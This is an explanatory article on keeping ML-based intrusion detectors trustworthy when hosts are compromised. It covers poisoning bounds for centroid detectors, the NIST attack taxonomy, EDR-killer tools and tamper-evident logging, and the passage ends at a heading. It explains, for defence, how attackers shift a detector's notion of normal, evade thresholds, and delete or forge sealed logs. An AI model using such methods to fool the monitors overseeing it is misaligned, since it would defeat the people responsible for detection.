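# Keeping AI-based attack detectors working when hosts are compromised or telemetry is poisoned

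## What a detector learns from hosts, and how an attacker reaches it

Intrusion detection means watching computers and networks for signs of a break-in. It relies on telemetry, the records of activity that hosts (computers and other devices), networks and sensors send to a central system. The traditional method compares telemetry with signatures, which are descriptions of known intrusions that experts write by hand. This works well for techniques already described but fails on new ones, so many security teams also use a detector, a model trained on past telemetry to mark new telemetry as normal or suspicious.

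The detector learns what normal behaviour looks like from the machines it guards, so an attacker who controls some of those machines can change what it learns. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes intrusions, which target a computer system, from attacks, which target the learner that monitors it. Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably. Usually the attacker wants the intrusion and attacks the detector to achieve it.

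In a hypothetical company with 1,000 hosts, an attacker controls 20. The security team does not know which 20 and may not suspect that any are compromised. It trains one detector on telemetry from all 1,000.

### One record, from host to response

Suppose a word processor on a laptop in the accounts department starts a command shell, a program that executes typed instructions. Word processors rarely do this in ordinary office work, but malicious documents often make them do it. The sensor, monitoring software on the laptop, records the time, the user, the two programs and the host name. Transport software sends this record over the company network to a collector, which stores it with that day's records from the other 999 hosts.

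The record then goes to scoring and to the training set. For scoring, software turns the record into features, which are numbers such as how often this pair of programs occurs together. The model uses the features to compute an anomaly score, which measures how far the observation lies from what the detector learned as normal. If the score exceeds the threshold, the team gets an alert, and an analyst investigates or an automatic rule cuts the laptop off from the network. The training copy stays in storage until the team next trains the detector, and then it becomes part of the definition of normal that the model applies to later records.

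*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain for network traffic. The software computes 83 statistical features for each flow (one exchange between two machines), drops six identifying columns such as addresses and timestamps, and passes the other 77 to a classifier. The design then blocks exploits, slows down floods of traffic, and responds to reconnaissance only by writing a log entry and alerting the team. A human can override any of these actions.

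### Learning with and without labels

A classifier trains on records labeled "normal" or "attack" and learns a boundary between the two. It needs examples of attacks and a person or program to label them. An anomaly detector trains on records that the team assumes are normal and flags any that lie far from them, so it can catch new kinds of intrusion.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study about the simplest detector of this sort. Training consists of taking the mean of all n training points, the centroid:

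c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The anomaly score of a new point x is its distance from that mean, ‖x − c‖, and the detector raises an alert when the distance exceeds a threshold r. It therefore treats any behaviour inside a ball of radius r around c as normal. The method doesn't check that the training points are harmless, so in the example company, the records from the 20 compromised hosts are averaged into the mean with the rest. This is called contamination, and an attacker can cause it unintentionally, just by being present when the team collects its data.

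Either kind of detector can make two types of error. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a false positive as a normal record that the detector flags, and a false negative as an intrusion that it classifies as normal. Raising the threshold for flagging a record reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Because intrusions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose that each of the 1,000 hosts sends 1,000 records a day and that 200 of those million records come from the intruder. A detector that catches all 200 and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest raises about 10,200 alerts, of which only about one in fifty is real. Apurba and colleagues cite the researcher Axelsson for the point that, at realistic traffic volumes, a one per cent false-positive rate means thousands of false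 alarms a day, which makes many detectors unusable in practice.

Because attacks are rare, accuracy is also a misleading measure of a detector's quality. Of the 3,540,241 flows in the same paper's dataset, 97.47 per cent are benign, so a program that labelled every flow benign would be 97.47 per cent accurate and detect no attacks. One of the three models that the researchers trained for comparison, a neural network, did label every flow benign. They report macro-averaged F1 instead, which combines missed attacks with false alarms and gives every class of traffic equal weight, however rare.

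### Why training never finishes

Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Data from a working company constantly violate this assumption. Network traffic varies with the time of day, as Kloft and Laskov note, and the requests programs make to the operating system depend on which applications are running. A detector last trained in January will raise alerts about the accounting package the company installed in March.

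Teams retrain their detectors every week, every night or, in the extreme case of online learning, after every record. Each round takes in new data that nobody has verified. An attacker only needs to be able to add data to the training set, not edit what is already there. Kloft and Laskov call this "append" permission, and anyone who can send traffic to a monitored machine has it. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2006 that gradual attacks on an online learner may be hard to detect because its predictions are supposed to change. Stopping retraining would close this route but cause more false positives.

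### Four ways in

The simplest way to interfere with a detector is to cut off its telemetry. An attacker can stop the sensor, as intruders do when they disable security software, or block its connection to the collector. The model still works, but it receives no data from that host to score. Defenders will notice the gap only if they track which hosts are reporting, and a gap doesn't prove an attack because uncompromised laptops also stop reporting when their owners close them.

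An attacker can also leave the sensor running and falsify what it sends. For example, the attacker can remove the record of a command shell and let everything else through, or resend data from an uneventful period the day before. The collector still receives the expected volume of data, but the data do not accurately describe what happened on the host.

An attacker can poison a detector through its training set, even when the records in it are accurate. If several compromised laptops start a harmless command shell from a word processor every day for a month, the next version of the model may treat the combination as ordinary. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues gives the example of a spam filter that counts words. The spammer first sends innocent messages containing the words of the planned advertisement in a different order, and the filter learns that those words are harmless. A more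 selective form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that applies only to inputs carrying a chosen pattern and lets them through.

Finally, the attacker can leave the model and the sensor alone and adapt the intrusion until its true record scores below the threshold. Tan and colleagues did this in 2002 to stide, a detector that compares short sequences of system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) with sequences from normal operation. According to the same paper by Barreno and colleagues, Tan's team altered two known exploits so that the shortest unfamiliar sequence was longer than the stretch of calls stide examined at one time, which made every stretch it examined look normal.

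One compromised host is enough to attempt all four, because the same stream of records is used for scoring and training. The attacker can spend weeks shaping the training data, then carry out the theft in a form that scores low, delete any records that still look odd, and stop the sensor if that fails. An attacker who listens to the application that the detector protects can also collect roughly the same innocent data that the detector trained on, so Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who knows the trained model precisely at every moment. That assumption is pessimistic for a large company, where one laptop shows only part of the data, but it is safer to design for.

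A defence against one of these routes may not work against the others. For example, cleaning the training data does not recover a record that the sensor never sent.

### Hiding an intrusion, or burying the team

Attacks on detectors also differ in the type of error they are meant to cause. An integrity attack causes false negatives, so the detector classifies an intrusion as normal. An availability attack makes the detector useless, usually by causing false positives.

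An attacker can poison a system that learns to recognise computer worms so that it misses malicious traffic (an integrity attack) or blocks legitimate traffic (an availability attack). The 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues includes an early example of each. Polygraph derived signatures from samples of malicious traffic. Newsome and colleagues showed that an attacker could put the same irrelevant feature into every sample Polygraph learned from. The resulting signature required that feature, so later malicious traffic without it went through. Autograph identified infected machines because they scanned the network, then learned blocking rules from the traffic those machines sent. Chung and Mok had a machine scan the network until Autograph classed it as infected, then had it send imitations of legitimate requests. Autograph learned to block the legitimate requests as a result.

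Even a fairly low false-positive rate can make a detector unusable. In experiments on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, Barreno and colleagues sent messages full of dictionary words, which taught the filter to associate those words with spam. The weakest version of the attack produced a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, which they judged high enough to make the filter unusable.

With an intrusion detector, the same pressure falls on the company's analysts. If each of the 20 compromised hosts sets off 500 alerts a day, the analysts face 10,000 of them, and eventually someone raises the threshold or mutes the rule. Kloft and Laskov and Barreno and colleagues (2006) both describe getting operators to switch the system off as an aim of such attacks. The availability attack then has the same result as an integrity attack, because intrusions go undetected.

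### The standard names

Researchers have used terms inconsistently. For instance, "red herring" refers to the integrity attack on Polygraph, but Kloft and Laskov use it for junk data that causes false alarms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary, AI 100-2. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

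The taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models, which include most detectors, by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning occurs during training and evasion after deployment. The objectives are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, which covers theft of information about a model or its data. The six capabilities are control of training data, control of testing data (the inputs to a finished model), control of the model's parameters, control of its source code, query access, and "label limit", which means the attacker cannot choose the labels on the poisoned records. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, through gray-box to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing.

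| Way in | What the attacker does | Closest NIST name |
|---|---|---|
| Missing telemetry | Stops the sensor or blocks its records | None |
| False telemetry | Forges or deletes records | Evasion (NISTAML.022) if a forged record goes to scoring, poisoning if it goes to training |
| Poisoned training data | Supplies records for the detector to learn from | Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), or data poisoning (NISTAML.013) where the aim is availability |
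| Manipulated inputs | Adapts the intrusion to score below the threshold | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |

The entry is empty because Vassilev and colleagues deliberately cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, leaving attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A team that used NIST's AI 100-2 as its only checklist would therefore miss the silent host. According to the report's publication page, NIST found an error in June 2025 on page x, where the index of attack names begins, and has left the correction to a future update. The error could affect anyone copying the identifiers.

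The taxonomy does not clearly separate integrity poisoning from availability poisoning. It describes availability poisoning as indiscriminate damage to the whole model, yet it includes attacks on detectors in industrial plants under that heading. Operators retrain these detectors as the plant's signals drift, and the attacker imitates corrupted sensors during retraining so that real attacks later go undetected. The taxonomy also puts poisoning of centroid detectors under availability, whereas Kloft and Laskov class their own attack on such a detector as an integrity attack. Defenders are better off asking which error will increase, since missed intrusions and floods of alerts call for different measures.

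### Mean, median and breakdown point

The centroid detector defines normal by a mean, which is a poor choice when an attacker supplies some of the data. For example, eight uncompromised hosts report 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and two compromised hosts report −9 each. The first eight values add up to 8 and the other two to −18, so the mean of all ten is −1, far from any value a host reported.

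The median is the middle value when the numbers are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if the count is even. Here the fifth value is 0.9 and the sixth is 1.0, so the median is 0.95. If the two compromised hosts report −9,000 instead, the mean drops to about −1,799 but the median stays at 0.95.

A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest. Discarding two at each end removes both false values, along with two honest ones at the top, and gives 0.95 again. Discarding only one at each end leaves one false value of −9 and gives about −0.28. The method works if the defender trims at least as many values from each end as the attacker can place on one side, so the defender has to guess that number beforehand.

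Statisticians measure a procedure's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, which Barreno and colleagues described in 2010 as the level of contamination at which an attacker can manipulate the procedure arbitrarily. Given ten values, an attacker must corrupt one to move the mean arbitrarily far, three to move a trimmed mean that discards the two highest and two lowest, and five to move the median.

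At the company, if 980 hosts report 1 and the 20 compromised ones report −49, the mean is zero but the median stays at 1. If the honest values varied more, the median would move ten places down their ranking, however extreme the false reports were. That small shift may still be enough to hide an intrusion that already scores just above the threshold. The attacker's share of the training data, written ν, is 2 per cent only if all 1,000 hosts contribute equally. If the compromised hosts each send ten times as many records as the others, ν rises to about 17 per cent.

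## Working out how far an attacker's share of the data can move a detector

### Counting records instead of hosts

The attacker's share ν is a fraction of the training records, so a team that has estimated how many hosts the attacker controls still has to convert that number. Suppose the attacker controls k of N hosts, and each of these contributes m times as many records as an ordinary host. Then

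ν = km / (km + N − k)

For the example company, this gives the earlier figures of 2 per cent if m is 1 and about 17 per cent (200/1,180) if the compromised hosts send ten times the usual volume.

A per-host cap limits how many records from one host enter the training set in a given period, which removes most of the advantage of sending more records. The cap should apply only to the training copy of the data. If it also applied to scoring, an attacker could use up a host's quota with harmless records and then carry out the intrusion unscored.

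A cap set above what most hosts produce still lets compromised hosts supply more than their share of the data. Suppose the team allows 1,000 training records per host per day, but an ordinary laptop produces only 500. If the 20 compromised hosts each send the maximum, they supply 20,000 records against 490,000 from uncompromised hosts, so ν is 3.9 per cent, almost double what the team intended. Giving every host the same total weight, however many records it sent, brings ν back to 2 per cent. Busy servers will then probably cause more false alarms, because they do more varied things than laptops and now make up less of the training set. The team could train a separate detector for servers, but it would then have to work out ν within that group. If 10 of the 20 compromised hosts are among 50 servers, ν for the server detector is 20 per cent.

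ν can also rise without any host sending more than usual. If only 100 uncompromised hosts are on at night, 20 compromised ones that stay on supply a sixth of the night's records. A detector that learns from a few hours at a time is therefore more exposed than one that learns from a month.

A cap on each reporting host's share of the data also misses records that the attacker causes on other hosts. An uncompromised web server logs whatever requests outsiders send it, so the team would have to cap by sender, and an attacker may have many addresses. Fake participants cause the same problem when several sites train a detector together.

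### How one record moves the centre

To work out how ν affects detection, the team needs a model of how the detector learns. Kloft and Laskov analyse a centroid detector that updates its mean after every record it accepts as normal and discards every record it flags. Its threshold, the radius r, stays fixed.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion, A, which lies outside the ball of normal behaviour. The attacker sends records that fall inside the ball but pull the mean toward A, until the ball has moved far enough to cover it. The measure of progress is the relative displacement,

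D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

where c₀ is the centre before the attack, cᵢ is the centre after i records, and a is an arrow of length one pointing from c₀ to A. D is the number of radii that the centre has moved toward the intrusion. An intrusion 1.5 radii from the original centre needs D = 0.5, because once the centre has moved half a radius straight toward it, the remaining distance is exactly one radius and the detector raises no alert.

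The most effective record lies on the line from the centre to A, right at the edge of the ball. If it were further out, the detector would discard it, and if it were closer in or off to one side, it would pull less. Such a record lies one radius from the centre. In a window of n records it has a weight of 1/n, so it moves the centre by 1/n of a radius. The attacker places the next record at the edge of the ball in its new position and gains another 1/n. If the attacker supplies all the new records, after i of them

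D = i / n

With a window of 1,000 records, D = 0.5 takes 500 hostile records and D = 2 takes 2,000. The number needed grows only in proportion to the distance D, and Kloft and Laskov conclude that this "cannot be considered secure".

Nelson and Joseph had reached a more encouraging result in 2006, for a detector that keeps all its data. There the first hostile record has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the next 1/(n + 2), and so on, because the pile of data keeps growing. Kloft and Laskov give their own proof of this result. Adding up the weights gives

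D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Turned around, the attacker needs at least n(eᴰ − 1) records, which grows exponentially with the distance.

| Displacement D | Hostile records, fixed window of 1,000 | Hostile records, all data kept, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | at least 197 |
| 0.5 | 500 | at least 649 |
| 2 | 2,000 | at least 6,389 |
| 5 | 5,000 | at least 147,413 |

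Keeping all the data helps a great deal against distant intrusions but hardly at all against close ones. The real exploits that Kloft and Laskov later tested were all close, with none requiring a displacement above about 0.18.

A detector that never discards old data also adapts slowly. After two years of steady collection, a month of new behaviour makes up only 4 per cent of its data. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise. With a window of 100,000 records, an attacker has to send 100 times as many records as with a window of 1,000 to move the detector the same distance, but the detector also responds 100 times more slowly to legitimate change. Barreno and colleagues described the general trade-off in 2006, noting that a learner that is more strongly influenced by its data adapts better but is easier to attack.

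### Choosing which old record to drop

A detector with a fixed window has to remove something whenever a new record arrives. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules. The detector can subtract the current mean (which avoids storing individual records), drop a random record, drop the oldest, or drop the one nearest to the new record. The formula D = i/n is exact if the detector subtracts the mean and holds on average if it drops records at random.

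Dropping the oldest record is somewhat worse for the defender at first, although they treat it as a similar case. The dropped records predate the attack and lie around the old centre, so the detector loses the data that were holding the mean back. With a window of 1,000 records, an attacker would need about 406 to reach D = 0.5, compared with 500 under the simple formula. A rolling window of the last 30 days works this way, so teams shouldn't treat i/n as a worst case.

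Dropping the nearest neighbour offers little protection for security telemetry, which usually has many features. In principle, similar hostile records would mostly replace one another and leave the honest ones in place. Kloft and Laskov tested this on artificial data with a window of 100 records and between 2 and 100 features. At each step, the attacker chose the position that gave the largest gain after allowing for the record that would drop out. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of hostile records. With few features it moved about as slowly as in a detector that keeps everything, but with 100 features it moved faster than under the plain rule of subtracting the mean.

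### When honest hosts keep sending

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker supplies every new record. If the attacker supplies only 2 per cent of them, 49 honest records arrive for each hostile one and pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov model this by making each new record hostile with probability ν and honest otherwise, with the honest records scattered around the original centre.

The calculation is a balance between two pulls. A hostile record at the edge of the ball moves the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest record moves it back by D/n on average, because the centre is now D radii away from the middle of the honest data. The expected displacement therefore changes with each record as follows:

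E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + ν/n − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)/n

The advance stops when the two pulls are equal, which happens when ν = (1 − ν)D. The expected displacement therefore never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

This fraction is the number of hostile records per honest record, so a team can calculate it from the host count. If every host sends the same number of records, it is 20/980, or 0.020. If the compromised hosts send ten times as many as usual, it is 200/980, or 0.204.

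| Compromised hosts out of 1,000 | Limit on expected D, equal contributions | Limit on expected D, ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.204 |
| 50 | 0.053 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 1.111 |

Without a cap, 20 compromised hosts can move the centre about as far as 170 could with one.

The same formula gives the share of the data an attacker needs for a given intrusion, ν = D/(1 + D). The intrusion at 1.5 radii needs D = 0.5, so the attacker must supply a third of all training records. An attacker with a smaller share will fail on average, even after years of trying. At ν = 2 per cent, the centre moves 62 per cent of the way to its limit after the first n records, counting both honest and hostile ones, and about 95 per cent after 3n. After that, more hostile records only hold it in place. This limit is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential one,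 under which a distant intrusion needs far more hostile records but is still possible.

The limit applies to the expected displacement, and chance can carry the centre past it in a particular run. The variation shrinks as the window grows. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attacker with 5 per cent of the data and a window of 100,000 records. Over 500,000 records and ten runs, the average displacement followed the theoretical curve closely. (One sentence in the journal version prints the condition for failure the wrong way round. An attack fails when the intrusion lies *further* outside the ball than ν/(1 − ν) radii.)

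### Adding a limit on false alarms

The derivation assumes the detector learns from every honest record. In practice, as the ball moves toward the intrusion, honest records on the far side fall outside it, and the detector flags and discards them. These records would have pulled the centre back hardest. The attacker's share of the records the detector learns from therefore rises, and the centre moves faster.

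But each honest record that falls outside the ball is also a false alarm, which gives the team a way to notice. Kloft and Laskov add a limit, α, on the fraction of honest records that the detector may flag. If the fraction goes above α, the team restores a safe state, an earlier trusted version of the detector, and the attacker has to start again. In the 2010 preprint the detector also stops updating for a while. With this rule in place the limit becomes

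E(D) ≤ (ν/(1 − ν) + α) / (1 − α)

For ν = 5 per cent and α = 1 per cent, this gives about 0.063, compared with 0.053 in the simpler model. A loose limit matters more when ν is small. At ν = 2 per cent, the same α raises the figure from 0.020 to 0.031, an increase of about half.

The rule works only if the team can measure the false alarm rate on honest records. The total number of alerts is not a suitable measure, because an attacker can trigger any number of them from compromised hosts. Kloft and Laskov propose caching new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate with confidence, and only then training the detector on it.

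The model counts every reset as a defeat for the attacker. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to hide one intrusion. But an attacker who would settle for an outdated detector could trigger resets on purpose, and the formula has no term for that.

### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests they recorded over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Germany. They drew a random sample of 2,950 from 145,069 requests. They also used 69 attack instances from 20 classes, each based on a different exploit in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They adjusted details such as web addresses so that the attacks would not stand out for irrelevant reasons.

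The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Before any poisoning, it scored an average of 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of detection at false-positive rates below 1 per cent.

In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector kept a window of 250 requests and, each time it added a new one, dropped that request's nearest neighbour. For each of the 20 classes, Kloft and Laskov picked one instance and poisoned the detector until it accepted that instance. This took a number of requests equal to between 2 and 35 per cent of the window, so fewer than 90 in the hardest case.

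The centre moved at only about half the speed given by the simple formula D = i/n. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to approximations they had to make because not every combination of three-byte sequences corresponds to a real request. Their workaround could make the hostile requests unusually long, which a defender might notice.

They then calculated what share of the traffic each exploit would require. They trained the detector on 1,000 requests, set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1 per cent of normal requests, measured how far outside the ball each exploit lay, and applied ν = D/(1 + D). The table below gives four of the 20 results, and the last two columns convert them to figures for the example company.

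| Exploit | Distance outside the ball, in radii | Critical ν | Hosts needed out of 1,000, equal contributions | Hosts needed at ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | about 55 | about 6 |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | about 88 | about 10 |
| IIS unicode attack | 0.153 | 13.3% | about 133 | about 15 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | about 152 | about 18 |

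The paper's text gives the range as 5 to 20 per cent, but the highest measured value is 15.2 per cent. The values for 15 of the 20 exploits are between 13 and 15.2 per cent, and the other five are below 10 per cent.

If distances in the company's host telemetry were the same as in these web requests, the cap would determine whether the attack could succeed. Twenty hosts with equal contributions could move the centre by 0.020, too little for any of the exploits, but at ten times the volume they could move it by 0.204, enough for all of them. There is no particular reason to expect the same distances in host telemetry, so a team would have to measure its own, using intrusions it wants to be sure of catching.

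Kloft and Laskov also ran the poisoning attack for the nearest and the farthest exploit, this time with honest requests mixed in. The predicted critical share for the WebDAV exploit was 15.2 per cent, and the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16. For the WebAdmin exploit, the prediction was 5.5 per cent, and the attack failed at 4.5 and succeeded at 6. (The paper prints "0.45" for the failed WebAdmin run, but the plot shows 0.045.) Both predictions fall between the failed and successful shares, even though the theory makes many simplifications.

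The evidence for the false-alarm limit is weaker. Kloft and Laskov chose α = 0.5 per cent as a level that would not disrupt normal operation, after measuring false alarms on a held-out set of 500 requests, where 0.5 per cent is only two or three requests. A company with a million records a day could measure the rate far more precisely, but its honest data would also vary far more. The honest requests in these simulations came repeatedly from one small pool, so normal behaviour couldn't change during the attack.

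### What the bounds take for granted

The theory also assumes that the honest data keep the same average throughout. Suppose a software update moves honest behaviour 0.04 radii toward the WebAdmin exploit. The attacker now shifts the centre from this new average, so a 2 per cent share can bring it to 0.04 + 0.020 = 0.060, just past the 0.058 that the exploit needs. Without the update, the attacker would have got only a third of the way. Such changes make gradual poisoning of a real detector harder to bound than these formulas suggest.

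The data used to compute the first mean must also be clean. The limit of ν/(1 − ν) holds only if the detector discards everything outside the ball, which it can't do until the ball has been set. If the 20 compromised hosts are already present when the team first computes the mean, the attacker can use extreme values to move it any distance. A cap reduces the number of such records, but limiting the effect of each one requires a filter or a more robust average.

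Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed in their model. They argue that analysts usually set the threshold by hand after looking at alarms, and that a radius learned from data would give the attacker another thing to poison. Their theory therefore doesn't cover software that recalculates the threshold every night.

In this model, the attacker can only add records to the training data. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, call this data injection. They distinguish it from data modification, where the attacker rewrites the training set, and logic corruption, where the attacker interferes with the learning algorithm. An attacker who has broken into the collector can also alter records from honest hosts, so ν then has little meaning.

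The assumption that the attacker knows the trained model exactly is conservative, because a real intruder would usually be less effective, as the half-speed attack on the web detector suggests.

### Neural networks and other detectors

Some of these results also apply to detectors that use neural networks, depending on which part keeps learning. The bounds still hold if a team trains a network once, freezes it, and uses it only to turn each record into a list of numbers, which a centroid detector then scores. The proofs use only distances and angles between points, so they apply after any fixed transformation of the data. Kloft and Laskov make this argument for kernels, functions that compare two records as if they had first gone through such a transformation.

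The team has to measure distances in the network's output, where an intrusion may lie much nearer to normal behaviour than it did in the raw features. The proof with the false-alarm limit also requires honest data to spread evenly on both sides of the centre along the line of attack, which they may not do after a complicated transformation. Kloft and Laskov reply that the bounds are still accurate in practice, but the poisoning experiments they point to used a linear kernel, which is the simplest case.

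If the network itself keeps training on new telemetry, the limit of ν/(1 − ν) no longer applies. The argument for that limit depends on every record having a weight of 1/n and every honest record pulling the centre back. In a network, one record changes many parameters, and honest records that look nothing like the intrusion may do little to undo the change. An attacker could train the network to accept one unusual pattern while its behaviour on everything else stays almost the same. The average of the data would hardly move, so a team watching only that average would not notice the attack.

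Detectors that judge a record by its neighbours raise a similar problem. The local outlier factor (LOF), for example, compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours. If an attacker can get a few dozen records into the training set close to the planned intrusion, that region no longer looks empty. The number needed depends on how many neighbours the method examines and hardly at all on the size of the training set. Two per cent of a million records is 20,000, far more than the attacker would need.

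*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the minimum number of poisoned records an attacker needs against LOF, the clustering method DBSCAN, and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data. Its estimates are a better guide for these detectors than a formula about means. It also proposes detecting the attack by the drift that the poisoned records cause, and reports that this is possible but makes the detector perform worse.

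The damage that a given share of poisoned data does to a classifier depends heavily on the dataset. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied models that first remove outliers and then fit the remaining data. On one dataset, 3 per cent of poisoned data raised the error on new examples from 12 to 23 per cent despite a simple defence. Two other datasets were resistant to attack. Their method calculates an approximate upper bound on the damage for a particular dataset and an attack that nearly reaches it, so a defender can check the estimate from above and below.

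According to *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, the same research found that removing points outside a sphere leaves the attacker more room when the data have many features. Neural detectors often use hundreds of features.

A team calculates ν, the attacker's share of the training data, the same way for any model. Per-host caps reduce it for a neural network just as they do for a centroid, so there is little reason to drop them when the theorem no longer applies. Without the theorem, though, the team can't calculate a safe level of ν. It can train copies of its detector on data containing 2 per cent and 17 per cent planted hostile records and check which intrusions each copy misses. But these tests cover only the poisoning methods the team tried, and a better attacker might need a smaller share.

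## Collecting telemetry that a compromised host cannot quietly alter or stop

Ransomware gangs now routinely disable a host's security software before they encrypt its files. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on the host, records what programs do and can block them, so at many companies it also supplies the detector's data. ESET (2026), a company that sells EDR software, tracked almost 90 "EDR killers", or tools that disable such software, in active use. Typically the attacker gains high privileges on the host, runs the EDR killer, and then starts the encryption program. ESET found that attackers would rather disable protection briefly but reliably than constantly disguise the encryption program.

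ESET describes several classes of tools that attackers use to disable security sensors. The simplest abuse administrative commands built into the operating system. Others misuse legitimate utilities for removing rootkits (malware that hides deep in the system). The most common class installs a legitimate but flawed driver and exploits the flaw to reach the kernel, the core of the operating system. A smaller but growing class doesn't touch the kernel and instead blocks the sensor's communication or suspends it. A suspended sensor may still appear in the list of running programs, so checking that list is not enough to confirm that the sensor is working.

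A gang called Gentlemen maintains these tools centrally and gives them to its affiliates, who rent its ransomware and carry out the intrusions. ESET's *Killing me gently* (2026) describes at least eight variants of the gang's in-house framework, GentleKiller, and reports that the gang often adapts newly published techniques within days. Another of the gang's tools, HavocKiller, had been used in intrusions since at least 23 January 2026 when it became public on 19 March, according to Help Net Security's *GentleKiller targets more than 400 security processes across 48 products*. Switching security products, or waiting for a description of the latest tool, is therefore a weak defence.

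Attackers also edit a host's existing logs. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that 72 per cent of incident response specialists had found tampered logs during an investigation. A team has to assume that an attacker with high privileges can stop or alter any sensor on the host, but it can still protect the records made before the takeover and make sure it notices when new records stop.

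### Sealing each record

When the word processor on the accounts laptop starts a command shell, the sensor records it. If that record is still only on the laptop when the attacker takes full control a few minutes later, the attacker can delete it.

Ideally, a host would send every record to the collector immediately, but waiting for safe storage after each one slows the host prohibitively (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, *HARDLOG*, 2022). Existing systems therefore protect records in batches, for example after tens of seconds, and an attacker can alter any record not yet protected. *HARDLOG* instead attaches a separate audit device to the host. Few companies would fit one to every laptop, and laptops also spend time offline, when they cannot reach the collector.

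*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method for securing logs on hosts that contact a trusted machine only occasionally. It uses two standard tools, a one-way hash and a message authentication code (MAC). The hash turns data into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The MAC is a tag computed from a message and a secret key, and only someone with the key can produce it.

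The host and the collector begin with a shared secret key, A₀. Leaving out encryption and some labels, the host then does the following for each record j:

1. It hashes the record together with the previous chain value: Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, record j). A change to any earlier record would alter every chain value after it.
2. It computes a tag, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), and stores it with the record.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ).
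4. It erases Aⱼ.

The collector has A₀, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. The full method also encrypts each record with a key derived from Aⱼ, which stops an intruder from reading old records.

Suppose record 5,000 is the record of the command shell, and the attacker takes control just after record 5,040. The attacker finds the key A₅₀₄₁ in memory. To change record 5,000, the attacker would have to make a new tag with A₅₀₀₀, but the host has erased that key, and nobody can run the hash backwards from A₅₀₄₁ to recover it. But the attacker can compute A₅₀₄₂ and all later keys.

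The host has to seal each record quickly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can gain full control while the records of the break-in are still waiting in a queue, and alter them there. The paper's system seals each record immediately inside the kernel, before passing it on. The paper assumes that there is enough time between the record's creation and the takeover to do this, but not enough to send the record to another program for sealing.

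### Lies, wiped logs and logs that end early

Sealing cannot protect records written after the takeover, as Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge. The attacker has the current key and can write false records with valid tags, and a detector that assumes its logs are accurate will score them like any others. The tags also don't show when the takeover happened, so an attacker could log a fake break-in hours after the real one to make investigators trust the false records written in between. Nor does sealing prevent poisoning with accurate records, because the host seals those correctly too.

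Cryptography cannot stop an attacker from deleting a log, and it can reveal the deletion only when the host next contacts the trusted machine.

Deleting records from the end of a log is harder to detect. If the attacker deletes records 5,000 to 5,040, the remaining 4,999 still have valid tags, and the log looks as if someone had closed the laptop at that point. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the host writes a sealed closing record at every normal shutdown and then erases the key. The attacker can't forge a closing record at position 5,000 without A₅₀₀₀, so a log without one is suspicious, although crashes and flat batteries also leave logs without one.

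Zhao and colleagues use a single running tag that combines the tags of all records so far. The host overwrites it after each new record and occasionally stores an encrypted copy. To present the shortened log as complete, the attacker would need the running tag from just after record 4,999, which no longer exists in readable form. An auditor can use the encrypted copies to find how much of an altered log is still genuine. But if the host never reports again, there is no tag to check.

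A collector needs counters and heartbeats to detect missing telemetry. A counter numbers the records, so if record 5,041 arrives right after record 5,020, 20 are missing. A heartbeat is a short sealed message giving the current count, which the host sends on a fixed schedule even if nothing has happened. It lets the collector distinguish a host with no new records from one whose records are being blocked.

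In the example, the attacker can't produce a valid heartbeat that reports a count of 4,999, because the key for that position is gone. If the attacker has deleted the records, the heartbeats must reveal the gap or stop. But an attacker who leaves the old records alone can keep sending valid heartbeats with the current key and make up everything else.

### Having other hosts check the log

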